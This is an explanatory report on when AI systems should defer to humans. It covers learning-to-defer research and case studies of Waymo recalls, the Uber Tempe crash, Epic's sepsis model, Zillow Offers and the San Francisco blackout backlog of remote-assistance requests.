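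The researchers compared two methods of learned deferral with five that escalate when an uncertainty estimate passes a threshold. One learned method trains a classifier with a "defer" class in a single stage. The other trains an ensemble first, then feeds its outputs to a small network that either answers or defers. The uncertainty methods were plain softmax, an ensemble, SWAG, Monte Carlo dropout and a Bayesian neural network. All seven used the same basic architecture. For the images each system kept, the researchers measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on healthy eyes and the accuracy on eyes with glaucoma. This figure should rise as a system defers more, provided it defers the right images.

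On ordinary test images, both learned methods did this at first, but one got worse after deferring about 15% of the images and the other after about 40%. The two-stage method had learned a shortcut of deferring mostly images with glaucoma, whether or not it would have classified them correctly. The deferral rate of both methods was also hard to adjust, because changing it meant retraining them with a different deferral cost, and a slight change in that cost could alter the rate greatly.

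The researchers then added noise or blur to the images at five levels of intensity. The learned methods became even more sensitive to the cost setting. Lowering the deferral cost sometimes made the single-stage method defer less. On noisy images, the two-stage method's accuracy fell at every deferral rate, so it was deferring images it would have classified correctly and keeping ones it got wrong.

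SWAG gave the best results on the altered images. On noisy images, only SWAG and the Bayesian network still became more accurate as they deferred more, but the Bayesian network's uncertainty estimates were so small that useful thresholds differed only in the fourth or fifth decimal place. Monte Carlo dropout did worst, becoming less accurate as it deferred more even on ordinary images. The researchers had applied dropout only near the end of the network, and in Ovadia and colleagues' benchmark, randomizing only the last layer also helped little. All the uncertainty methods were overconfident, and their thresholds were also hard to set, since a small change sometimes sent every image to a person.

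Wundram and Baumgartner also tested the seven systems on photographs from a camera that had not supplied any of the training images. None classified these acceptably, so the researchers did not assess deferral. It would still have been useful to know how many images each system kept rather than escalated, since a safe system would have escalated nearly all of them.

The study covers one dataset and two learned methods, as Wundram and Baumgartner acknowledge. Both methods' training losses use a fixed penalty for deferring in place of a real doctor's answers, so the systems could not learn where a particular doctor was strong or weak. The results are therefore evidence against training a "defer" output to recognize the model's own errors on altered images, but they provide less evidence about the benefit of matching cases to an expert.

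Charusaie and Samadi (2024), in *A Unifying Post-Processing Framework for Multi-Objective Learn-to-Defer Problems*, offer a way to build unfamiliar inputs into the rule. The developer sets a limit on the share of out-of-distribution cases that the model may decide alone, and the framework finds the most accurate rule within that limit. In effect, the rule subtracts a penalty from the model's side of the comparison:

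defer when h(x) ≥ p(x) − k × (how common x is among unfamiliar inputs ÷ how common it is among familiar ones).

The constant k is as large as the limit requires. If an input is 50 times as common among the unfamiliar cases and k is 0.01, the penalty is 0.5, so even a model with 95% confidence would defer to an expert who is right half the time. But the developer has to describe the unfamiliar inputs in advance to compute the ratio, and a new camera may produce images that match neither the familiar inputs nor the unfamiliar ones the developer described. The paper's experiments concern fairness constraints, so they don't show how well the constraint on unfamiliar inputs works.

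### Experts who get tired

Mou and colleagues changed the rule so that the expert's reliability can depend on time. At step t of a working session, the system should defer when

h_t(x) ≥ p(x),

where h_t(x) is the expert's chance of being right at that moment. To estimate it, they added a recurrent network, which carries information from one case to the next. For each case, it receives the features of the input and a record of whether the expert's last answer was right. In training, that record is complete. In use, the system can only learn how the expert did on cases it deferred, and only if someone later checks the answers. If it didn't defer the last case, it keeps the most recent result it has.

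On three tasks, they compared this with a standard deferral system that ignores time. For photographs of ten kinds of object, the simulated experts followed the accuracy of three real annotators, which had dropped during their sessions. For 224,316 chest X-rays, the simulated radiologist tired over each day and recovered less towards the end of the week. For 24,783 tweets that might contain hate speech, the researchers invented three patterns of expert performance: a steady decline, a warm-up followed by fatigue, and improvement with practice.

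| Task and expert | Standard deferral | Time-aware deferral |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs, annotator 454 (accuracy) | 90.38% | 93.70% |
| Photographs, annotator 1004 | 91.51% | 93.66% |
| Photographs, annotator 54 | 93.93% | 94.84% |
| X-rays, general patients (AUROC) | 0.792 | 0.836 |
| X-rays, emergency patients | 0.774 | 0.806 |
| Tweets, steady decline (accuracy) | 90.70% | 92.05% |
| Tweets, warm-up then fatigue | 91.14% | 92.48% |
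| Tweets, improvement with practice | 93.03% | 93.90% |

The AUROC here measures how well the whole system ranks X-rays with a given finding above those without it. A hospital would probably see smaller gains on X-rays than these, because the researchers exaggerated the radiologist's fatigue to make differences between the methods visible.

Nearly all of the improvement on photographs came from learning when the expert usually gets tired. Withholding all feedback about the expert's answers lowered performance by at most 0.36 percentage points. Feedback still helped slightly on average when it arrived only every ten steps, was wrong 30% of the time, or covered a quarter of the deferred cases.

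Feedback mattered more when the expert's accuracy changed in a way that had not happened in training. The researchers lowered it by 15 points for five steps. For annotator 1004, the system's advantage over standard deferral shrank from 2.15 points to 0.74, and feedback accounted for 0.39 of what was left. The advantage returned once the expert's accuracy recovered.

In another test, sessions ran for ten steps beyond the 50 used in training. For annotator 454, the recurrent system was still at least 5.7 points more accurate than standard deferral. For annotator 54, it was 1.58 points less accurate than standard deferral when the expert's accuracy dropped by ten points at the end of the usual session. A simpler version, which has a separate "defer" output for each step and reuses the last one after step 50, beat standard deferral in every case.

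In the main tests, an expert's chance of being right depended only on the time, not on the difficulty of the case. Mou and colleagues checked this simplification by replaying each annotator's actual answers to 200 images. The gains were similar, at 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, though the last was too small to distinguish from chance. But the researchers assume that the inputs and right answers stay the same. An agent facing unfamiliar inputs would also need a current estimate of its own reliability, which this method doesn't provide.

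A time-aware system can be riskier than a standard one because it keeps more cases when the expert seems to be doing badly. If it is overconfident about those cases, nobody will see its errors. It will also collect less feedback about the expert, so it may not notice when the expert recovers. Mou and colleagues suggest occasionally deferring a case to check how the expert is doing.

The system can also tire the expert by deferring too much. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) describes a system that bases each decision on the expert's accumulated workload as well as the difficulty of the case. Early in a session, it leaves easy cases to the model to keep the expert fresh. If the expert becomes severely fatigued, it gives cases back to the model.

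### New experts and continued learning

A system trained on one radiologist's answers may work poorly with another. *Learning to Defer to a Population*, a 2024 paper by Tailor and others cited by Mou and colleagues, uses meta-learning, which trains a system to adapt quickly, so that it can work with an expert it has never encountered.

*No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) uses conformal prediction, instead of a trained deferral rule, to find the plausible answers for each case. If there are several, it sends the case to the expert best suited to it, based on a small set of each expert's past answers. The method matched or outperformed learned deferral when data were scarce, with up to 91.3% fewer expert labels. A hospital could add a new radiologist by collecting a few of their answers. But the paper leaves changes in experts' performance to future work, so someone would have to decide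 when to collect new answers.

A system can also keep learning while in use. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) allows the inputs to change arbitrarily from one case to the next, and experts to come and go and become more or less accurate. Only the rule that links each input to its right answer has to stay fixed. After each case, the system learns only whether the action it chose was right. If it answers wrongly, it isn't told the right answer.

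At round t, the system usually takes the action with the highest score, but with probability γ it picks an available answer or expert at random to learn about the alternatives. In the general version of the theory, γ starts at 0.5 and then falls as t^(−1/3), to 0.1 after 1,000 rounds and 0.01 after a million. Under certain assumptions, the system's average loss then approaches that of the best fixed rule of the same form.

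Dang and colleagues tested the method on 100,000 news stories in four categories. Each of three simulated experts knew two categories, and the categories they knew changed over time. The system learned to send stories mostly to experts who were right about them. But for the first 400 stories, half of its choices were random by design. It picked at random from four answers and three experts, so most of these choices were guesses at the answer. Guessing may be acceptable for sorting news, but not for prescribing medicine. A medical system could limit its random choices to extra deferrals, which would take up the experts' time instead of putting patients at risk.

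### Deferring early in a course of treatment

Deferring after a wrong treatment may be too late. Joshi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty*, compare what would happen to the patient if the system deferred now with what would happen if it deferred one step later. The system defers if

Pr(long-term outcome if it waits < long-term outcome if it defers now − c) > τ,

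where c is the cost of using a clinician's time and τ is a safety threshold. To estimate this probability, the method uses past patient records to build many plausible models of how patients respond to treatment, with a separate model for each time step so that the response can change. It then counts the share of models in which waiting is worse.

The researchers tested this in a diabetes simulator where the patient's characteristics gradually changed, and on the records of 32,960 people with HIV, a virus that evolves in response to drugs. The table gives the expected outcome (higher is better) and the share of decisions deferred for the simulator and for one of the two HIV tests.

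| | Diabetes, outcome | Diabetes, deferred | HIV, outcome | HIV, deferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated treatment only | 13.2 | – | 5.8 | – |
| Clinician's treatment only | 34.2 | – | 14.1 | – |
| Sequential deferral | 36.9 | 40% | 14.8 | 34% |
| Same, assuming no change over time | 34.3 | 100% | 11.0 | 63% |
| Mozannar and Sontag's method | −15.2 | 1% | 3.8 | 29% |

Sequential deferral did about as well as the clinician's treatment or slightly better, while deferring to the clinician for at most 40% of decisions. A version that assumed patients' responses stayed the same deferred more and did worse, and in the simulator it deferred every time. Mozannar and Sontag's method, which evaluates each decision by its immediate result, deferred only 1% of the diabetes decisions and did worse than automated treatment alone. It wasn't designed for decisions whose effects build up over time.

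Allowing for uncertainty about the patient models also mattered. When the researchers used a single model instead of many, the HIV outcome fell from 14.8 to 9.3.

The "clinician" in the diabetes test was a simulated policy, and the HIV test used past records, so neither shows how a doctor would respond to being handed a patient in the middle of treatment. The method also learns how conditions change from records collected where the system will work, so a hospital would need enough of its own patients' histories to use it. A change that began after those records ended would not affect when the system deferred.

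## Deployed systems that went ahead in conditions they misjudged

When a deployed system makes a serious mistake, outsiders rarely learn how confident it was, because companies seldom publish internal scores. Regulators' filings and accident reports show what the system detected, what it did and sometimes how it classified what it detected. That can be enough to show that it went ahead when it should have stopped or asked, but seldom enough to tell whether it was overconfident, had low confidence that no rule acted on, or had no category for the thing that mattered. Recalibration would help only in the first case.

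### Driving into floodwater

Waymo's driverless taxis, which operate in a dozen U.S. cities, can get help from people. After one struck a child in Santa Monica in January 2026, an assistance agent in Michigan called 911 and later directed the car to the curb, according to the National Transportation Safety Board.

Waymo started service in San Antonio in February 2026, covering 60 square miles (Texas Public Radio, *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio*, 2026). Public records don't show how much flooding its software had encountered in training or testing. It may have been little, since several of Waymo's older markets, such as Phoenix and Los Angeles, flood less often than San Antonio, but the company had also operated in Atlanta and Austin.

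San Antonio's airport received 4.42 inches of rain on April 20, according to KSAT's *Waymo temporarily pauses San Antonio operations after vehicle entered flooded road* (2026). An empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a speed limit of 40 miles per hour. Waymo wrote in its recall filing, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), published by the U.S. road safety regulator NHTSA, that the car "detected potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed". The water swept the car into a creek, and crews recovered it four days later. Another empty Waymo car had already been stranded in high water in the city on April 4, according to WPXI's *Waymo recalls 3,800 robotaxis after glitch caused vehicles to enter flooded roads* (2026).

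The filing does not mention a request for remote help, so the car either didn't send one or sent one that had no effect. It describes the defect, which affected all 3,791 vehicles, as a tendency to slow but not stop for such water on higher-speed roads. Waymo left the form's field for the cause blank.

The documented failure is that the car went on after noticing the danger, which is hard to defend under the cost formula for escalation. If losing a car is 500 times as bad as asking a person, the car should go on only when it is more than 99.8% sure that the road is passable. Its confidence should be well below that for water it has flagged as potentially impassable.

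There are at least two possible reasons why the car kept going. The software may have underestimated the probability that the water was deep. Glen Chou, a Georgia Tech researcher quoted in WSB-TV's *Waymo pauses service in another state after Atlanta flooding issue* (2026), says that cars generally lack the equipment to measure the depth of a puddle precisely. That would explain a poor estimate, but a system that can't measure depth could still stop when the depth is unknown. Alternatively, because stopping in a fast lane is also dangerous, designers might have programmed the car to favor slowing down over stopping there. This would explain why the filing mentions only higher-speed roads, but Waymo has not given it as the reason.

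On the day of the accident, Waymo began using weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from places and times with a higher risk of flooding on high-speed roads. It applied this interim remedy to the whole fleet and decided four days later to issue a recall. The cars' own response to water had not yet changed, so the protection depended on Waymo knowing about a flood before a car reached it.

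It failed within a month, when another empty car got stuck on a flooded street in Atlanta on May 20. The storm had moved so fast that the National Weather Service had not yet issued a warning, watch or advisory, and Waymo's other internal triggers had not taken effect either, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car*. Waymo stopped service in Atlanta and then, ahead of forecast storms, in Texas.

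Waymo resumed service for San Antonio customers in September, after making its weather alerts react faster and improving the cars' detection of floodwater, according to CultureMap San Antonio's *Waymo reboots San Antonio robotaxis after April flooding incident* (2026). In November, the company paused service in San Francisco when several cars got stuck on flooded streets during a storm and caused traffic jams. Campbell (2026), in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, attributes the jams to cars that could not navigate the water. This description would fit both cars that drove in too far and cars that stopped rather than continue, but only the first kind would show that the original fault remained after the updates.

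### Closed freeways

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025, after years of preparation. Its engineers knew that freeways would bring unfamiliar situations. Before the launch, Pierre Kreitmann, a software engineering director, said that construction and police activity can be different on freeways (Baron, *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*).

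Five months later, cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones six times, on April 11 and 19, because they did not recognize the signs. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it improved the cars' awareness of closures. Then, on May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones into lanes where construction was under way. Waymo reported both episodes in its filing for the June recall of 3,871 vehicles (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, 2026).

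In the filing, Waymo says that in the May events the software may have prioritized avoiding other freeway dangers over staying out of the construction zone, failed to recognize the zone, or both. A confidence threshold would not stop a car that fails to recognize a construction zone, because the car treats the lane as ordinary and open and its confidence stays high. If the car recognizes the zone but enters to avoid another danger, it has the right information and weighs it badly.

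Passenger Elliot Slade, whose car entered a construction zone in May, told reporters that there were signs, lights and police in the distance, and that the car sped up (CBS News, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*). His account shows that the closure was obvious to a person, but it fits either explanation.

The filing doesn't mention any car asking for help before it entered. The remedy included more remote assistance for cars already inside a construction zone, which suggests that the existing help was inadequate even there. The new software also recognized construction zones better and gave them more weight against other hazards. It slowed the car when it detected that the car might be in one, so the car no longer has to be sure before it slows down.

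| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| April 11 and 19 | Six entries into closed freeway sections in Phoenix |
| After April 20 | Waymo restricts freeway driving and improves awareness of closures |
| May 18 | Seven cars enter closed lanes in the Bay Area |
| June 16–29 | Waymo installs new software on all driverless vehicles |
| June 25 | Freeway driving starts to resume |
| October 1 to November 6 | Eight closed-lane incidents |
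| November 9 | Three more |
| November 11 | California bars Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways |

The autumn figures come from the filing for a new recall (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). California's Department of Motor Vehicles said the November incidents happened after Waymo had taken corrective action over the May ones (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). In one of the November incidents, three cars entered an active construction closure on U.S. Route 101 near Burlingame.

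The first fix therefore did not stop the problem. It is hard to tell whether the fix reduced it, because the 13 events in the June filing are those that led to the recall and may not be a full count, and none of the reports gives the number of freeway miles driven before and after the fix. Waymo attributes the later entries to unusual circumstances, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. The update may have handled the kinds of closure seen in spring and failed on others. Waymo stopped freeway service across the country and was still working on a remedy when it announced the recall.

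On November 6, a Waymo car on Interstate 280 in San Francisco tried to pass police who were carrying out a traffic break, in which a patrol car with its lights on weaves slowly across all lanes to hold traffic back. The Waymo car briefly drove onto the shoulder before police blocked it. Hogan writes in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that he was confused the first time he encountered a traffic break, but slowed down because he could see that the police wanted no one to pass.

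There were probably no cones or closure signs for the software to recognize. A plausible explanation is that it treated the patrol car as a slow, erratic vehicle and tried to get around it, which would be reasonable with an ordinary car. If so, the fault was that the software had no category for this situation. This is an inference from the video and press accounts, since Waymo has not published what the car detected.

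### An officer out of sight

On the same day as the closed-lane recall, Waymo issued a second recall because of how its cars respond to police directing traffic by hand. Each recall covers 4,488 vehicles, apparently every driverless car Waymo has.

The second filing concerns a May 8 crash, which AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* summarizes. An officer signaled a car to stop at an intersection, and it stopped. Cross traffic then blocked its view of the officer. When the intersection looked clear, the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

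Waymo appears to have described the same crash in a report it submitted to the regulator in May, reproduced as Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026). The crash happened in Austin at 10:01 a.m., at 8 miles per hour, and injured no one. The other driver had entered the intersection on an officer's direction. This earlier narrative describes the Waymo car stopping and then going on after cross traffic had cleared, but omits the signal and the blocked view.

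The report also marks the car as within its operational design domain, the set of conditions in which its makers intend it to drive, so by the company's own definition the situation was not unfamiliar. The car had also interpreted the instruction correctly, but it wrongly treated the instruction as over once the officer was out of view. A low score for whether the officer still wanted the car to wait might have prompted a question to a remote assistant, but the software may not have estimated this. Waymo finished installing an update on November 6, six months after the crash.

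The regulator is also investigating whether a late-2025 update failed to stop Waymo's cars from passing school buses with flashing red lights. Most of the violations came after the company said it had deployed the update, according to The Straits Times.

### Uber's test vehicle in Tempe

A self-driving test vehicle operated by Uber, with a person behind the wheel, killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, on March 18, 2018. She was pushing a bicycle across a wide road at night, away from any crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board's 2019 report on the crash records in unusual detail how the software classified her.

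The vehicle's radar detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact. The software first classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, and switched between those two labels several times. It changed the label to bicycle 2.6 seconds before impact, back to unknown object at 1.5 seconds and to bicycle again at 1.2 seconds. It never classified her as a pedestrian. The software predicted an object's path from its past positions, but discarded those positions whenever the label changed. After each change, it treated her as a newly detected object, often a stationary one. The investigators also found that the designers had not accounted for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

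The software determined 1.2 seconds before impact that a collision was likely. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before emergency braking because false alarms had caused too many violent stops. During that second, the car neither braked nor warned the operator. The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before the car hit the pedestrian at 39 miles per hour, too late for the operator to act.

The operator could take over, but the design relied on her to notice hazards without being told. She had been watching a video on her phone. The Board named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and Uber's weak safety procedures and poor oversight of its operators as contributing factors. Some months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. It had also switched off the Volvo's own automatic braking while its software was driving. In Volvo's simulations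 of the crash, the automatic braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations.

The published record includes the system's labels but not its probabilities. Still, a label that keeps changing is a sign of uncertainty, much like a language model giving different answers to the same question. A designer could have made the car slow down when the label kept changing. Instead, each change erased the history that would have shown something moving steadily into the car's path. This is an interpretation, but the discarded history and the one-second delay are documented.

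Uber later removed the delay, kept an object's history when its label changed, left the Volvo's braking system on and put two people in each car. These changes addressed a design rule, a missing category and a failure of supervision, and none involved recalibrating a confidence score.

### A sepsis warning at another hospital

Epic, the largest supplier of hospital records software in the United States, offered hospitals a model that scored every patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors need to treat quickly. Epic had developed the model on about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. Epic's documentation gave AUROCs between 0.76 and 0.83.

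In a 2021 study in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, Wong and colleagues tested the model on 38,455 hospitalizations at Michigan Medicine from 2018 and 2019 and found an AUROC of 0.63. They used an alert threshold of 6, within the range Epic recommended.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 843 | 1,709 | 2,552 |
| No sepsis | 6,128 | 29,775 | 35,903 |
| Total | 6,971 | 31,484 | 38,455 |

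The model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, and 88% of its alerts were false. A hospital could lower the alert threshold to miss fewer patients, but the model ranks patients by risk so poorly that this would cause many more false alerts.

An alert is a kind of handover because it prompts a clinician to look at a patient. The model sent no alert for two in three patients with sepsis because their scores were too low. Unlike the robotaxis, it didn't act on its own, and staff could, and often did, recognize sepsis without it. The harm would come from any reassurance staff took from a missing alert, which this study did not measure.

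Part of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures may come from how the two sides measured performance, rather than from the move to a new hospital. Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before the onset of sepsis, and the AUROC rose to 0.80 when they included scores from up to three hours after onset. By then, staff may already have suspected sepsis and started to order tests and treatment, which makes the patient easier to identify and the warning less useful. So the model may have been no better at predicting sepsis in the hospitals where Epic built it. Only a test that measured performance the same way at both sites could separate the two explanations.

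Epic objected that the researchers had not tuned the model as hospitals are supposed to do before deployment. Tuning the threshold would not have changed the AUROC, though refitting the model on local patients might have. In 2022, Epic released a new version and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it.

### Zillow's house purchases

In 2018, the American property website Zillow began buying and reselling houses under the name Zillow Offers. It used software that relied on past sales to estimate what a house was worth and what it would sell for several months later, after repairs. In 2021, house prices rose unusually fast and then more slowly, so the relation between a house's features and its future price changed, which is a form of concept shift.

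Zillow bought 9,680 houses in the third quarter of 2021 and sold 3,032. It then wrote down the value of its housing inventory by about $304 million, because it had paid more for the houses than it now expected to recover. In November it closed its home-buying program and announced that it would cut about a quarter of its staff. Its chief executive, Rich Barton, blamed the difficulty of forecasting house prices.

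The company blamed its losses on forecasting error, but human decisions may also have contributed. People set the buying targets, and The Wall Street Journal reported that managers had raised offers above the software's prices to buy more houses. If so, the losses came partly from people overriding the model to pay more, and handing a decision to a person doesn't help if that person has a reason to go ahead.

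Selection by sellers may also have made the errors worse. Suppose Zillow makes offers on 100 houses, and its estimates are $20,000 too high for half of them and $20,000 too low for the other half. If the owners know what their houses are worth and accept only offers at or above that value, Zillow buys only the 50 houses it has overvalued. Its estimates are right on average over all 100 houses but $20,000 too high for every house it buys. Because real sellers know less than this and also care about speed and convenience, the effect would be weaker. It would also have existed before 2021, so it can't explain the sudden loss without the change in the market or the rapid growth in purchases.

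Zillow had months to discover its error, because each sale showed whether the forecast for that house had been right. But it was buying three times as many houses as it sold, so unchecked forecasts accumulated faster than checked ones.

### Common features and differences

In San Antonio, Austin and Tempe, the vehicle detected water, an officer's signal or an object ahead, but a rule allowed it to continue. Better calibrated scores would have made little difference under those rules. The closed-freeway cases are less clear, because some cars may never have detected the closure. The sepsis model comes closest to the problem of a misleading score, because its alerts depended directly on whether the score passed a threshold.

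The road failures were also rare compared with ordinary use. Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026) reports that Waymo was providing over half a million trips a week in May. At that rate, it would have made nearly three million trips in the 40 days that contained the 11 closed-lane incidents. Most of those trips would have avoided freeways, so a calibration figure averaged over all of them could look excellent even if the cars misjudged a large share of closures. The sepsis model, by contrast, did badly on ordinary patients every day, but it took researchers with access to the outcomes to show this.

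The fixes made after the road accidents mostly addressed the conditions of the most recent one. Waymo's weather controls did not cover a storm that arrived before the alerts, and its work on ramp-closure signs in Phoenix did not prevent cars from driving between cones near San Francisco. Uber's changes went further by removing the delay for every kind of hazard. A general rule of stopping or asking whenever something looks odd can also cause problems. When the power went out in San Francisco, Waymo cars halted in the middle of the streets (Semafor, *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding*, 2026).

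## When unfamiliar conditions trigger many escalations at once

During San Francisco's power cut, Waymo cars that were unsure how to proceed stopped and requested human help, as the car in San Antonio should have done at the floodwater. Hundreds of them were in the affected area, and the company couldn't answer them all promptly. Operators tend to staff for ordinary days, when one car's need for help has little to do with another's, but a power cut or a storm affects every copy of a system in the area at the same time.

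### The outage of December 20, 2025

A substation fire that Saturday cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses, nearly a third of the utility's customers in the city, according to Fortune (2025). Many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes a car asks a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to cross. The assistant gives advice without taking control, as Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) explains, and the car waits for the answer.

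Waymo (2026) described the day in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi passenger services. The San Francisco Chronicle obtained text messages between Mayor Daniel Lurie and Waymo's co-chief executive. Its article, *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026), appears in Mass Transit. Together, the filing and the article give this timeline.

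| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Noon | First signals go dark; cars cross without notable trouble |
| About 3 p.m. | Waymo starts calling cars back because its own facilities have lost power |
| 4 p.m. | Waymo tells the Chronicle that service continues |
| About 5 p.m. | Confirmation requests rise far above the usual number and answers slow down |
| 5:46 p.m. | Lurie texts that a car is blocking a fire truck |
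| About 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends service |
| 8:24 p.m. | Waymo's co-chief executive writes that all reported locations are clear |
| Next day | Service resumes, except where the power is still out |

The surge therefore came about five hours after the first signals failed. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo's Chinmay Jain blamed the scale of the blackout, which lasted into the evening, and the cars' cautious approach to fully dark signals, according to The Voice of San Francisco. The sun set at about 5 p.m. on the day of the blackout, and nightfall may have made the unlit intersections harder for the cars to judge, though Waymo does not give it as a cause.

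Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which a car could not proceed without outside help. That is almost two stops per car, but KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and the county's transportation authority, SFCTA, both report the stops as more than 1,500 stalled cars. Not all the stops happened at dark signals, since congestion and other drivers caused some. After over 96% of the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the car after the others.

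SFCTA reports that some of the stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them the substation fire that had caused the outage. City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and once spent 53 minutes on hold, so the phone line for reporting stuck cars failed at the same time as the system for freeing them.

Three days later, Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) gave the company's explanation. The cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but a "concentrated spike" in confirmation requests created a backlog, and slow answers added to the congestion. Waymo had introduced the checks as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages. The post does not separate the crossings that a person had confirmed from the rest, so readers can't tell from the total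 how safely the cars would have crossed on their own.

### A queue of 800 cars

Waymo has not published the number of requests it received that evening, but a hypothetical fleet of 800 cars can illustrate how such a backlog forms. Each car sends one request an hour, each answer takes 30 seconds, and ten assistants are on duty. The requests create 800 × 30 seconds, or 6.7 hours, of work every hour, so the assistants are busy 67% of the time. If cars send their requests independently, a standard queueing formula gives an average wait of under two seconds.

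If requests were independent, the ten assistants would almost never fall behind. They can answer 1,200 requests an hour, and the hourly number would typically vary by about 28 (the square root of 800) around its average of 800.

Now suppose the signals go dark and every moving car needs help ten times an hour. Demand is 6.7 times what the staff can handle. The queue doesn't grow forever, because a waiting car sends no new requests. It levels off when the cars that are still moving send requests exactly as fast as the staff answer them:

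moving cars × 10 requests an hour = 1,200 answers an hour.

That leaves 120 cars moving and 680 standing still. The table gives the same calculation for smaller surges.

| Requests per moving car per hour | Demand ÷ capacity | Cars standing still | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 7 | 2 seconds |
| 2 | 1.3 | 200 | 10 minutes |
| 5 | 3.3 | 560 | 28 minutes |
| 10 | 6.7 | 680 | 34 minutes |

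The staff can handle at most 1.5 requests per car per hour, so a 50% rise is enough to start a backlog. At ten requests per car per hour, about 430 cars are stopped after six minutes, which leaves little time to call in more people. Doubling the staff to 20 would still leave 560 cars stopped. Keeping up would take at least 67 assistants, and they might get less accurate as they hurry or tire, like the radiologists whose performance fell over a morning.

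Waymo told the March hearing that it had 70 remote assistants for about 3,000 cars nationwide, according to KQED. That is one for every 43 cars, compared with one for every 80 in the example, but fewer would be working at any moment if 70 is the total headcount. Jain said the company could put more assistants on duty as demand rose. A national pool makes a local surge easier to absorb, but cars in other cities may then wait longer too.

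### Making cars ask less

Waymo's remedy was to reduce the number of requests for help. It now marks regions that are in a blackout, which gives the cars there more context and, the company says, lets them cross dark signals "more decisively". It also set up an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals.

Having a person mark the region affected by a blackout is better than just lowering the confidence threshold. Hundreds of cars send nearly the same question during a blackout, and marking the region once answers it for all of them. It also helps the cars work out why a signal looks dark. The cause might be a single broken light or a camera problem, but knowing that the power is out makes an outage a much more likely explanation.

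But a person looking at a particular intersection may notice things that a regional marker leaves out. Police directed traffic by hand at some intersections during the outage, and a car that treats those as four-way stops may drive against an officer's signal. Waymo's cars had trouble with officers in other conditions, as in the Austin crash five months later. A wrong marker would also mislead every car in the region at once.

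Lowering the threshold would more directly trade one failure for the other. The best threshold falls as asking does more harm, and with a long queue, asking means blocking an intersection for half an hour. If an error is 500 times as bad as an ordinary request, as in the floodwater example, and the queue makes asking ten times as bad, the threshold drops from 99.8% to 98%. In the worst case, with every decision right at the threshold, 7,000 crossings would then include 140 errors instead of 14. Those figures assume calibrated scores, and a blackout is the kind of change that could make the scores too high. A small reduction in requests also wouldn't clear the streets. In the table, halving them from ten to five still leaves 560 cars standing.

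William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, told the Chronicle that letting the cars proceed without the extra check could have resolved the traffic jams. He is probably right, but whether it would have been safe depends on how often assistants corrected a car that was about to proceed, which Waymo has not published. According to SlashGear's *California Bans Waymo From Freeways As Mishaps Stack Up* (2026), Waymo had also reportedly made its cars drive more aggressively, which may have led to rasher behavior. The article doesn't establish that this caused any of the freeway incidents.

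### What regulators did

The two state agencies that license robotaxis both said they were looking into the outage, according to a Reuters article in the Cyprus Mail (2025). One of them, the Department of Motor Vehicles, was also drafting rules setting safety and responsiveness standards for remote drivers. At a Public Utilities Commission conference on January 9, Waymo acknowledged a "small number of instances" in which its cars had obstructed emergency vehicles, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Waymo called the number of stops confidential, then released it three weeks later.

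In the same filing, Waymo argued that the outage raised no safety or reliability issue for the commission's new rules. It also opposed a required response time for passenger support, because staffing needs change as a fleet grows and its cars handle more by themselves. Average staffing needs are a poor guide to how many staff a surge requires, though Waymo's description may be fair for ordinary days.

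San Francisco can't regulate robotaxis, but a 2024 state law requires companies, from July 2026, to connect first responders to a person within 30 seconds. The rule covers the phone line, so a company could comply and still leave its cars waiting for help. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road safety regulator, wants the federal government to require backup remote staff for catastrophic failures. She and Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University also want extra permit requirements for fleets above a certain size.

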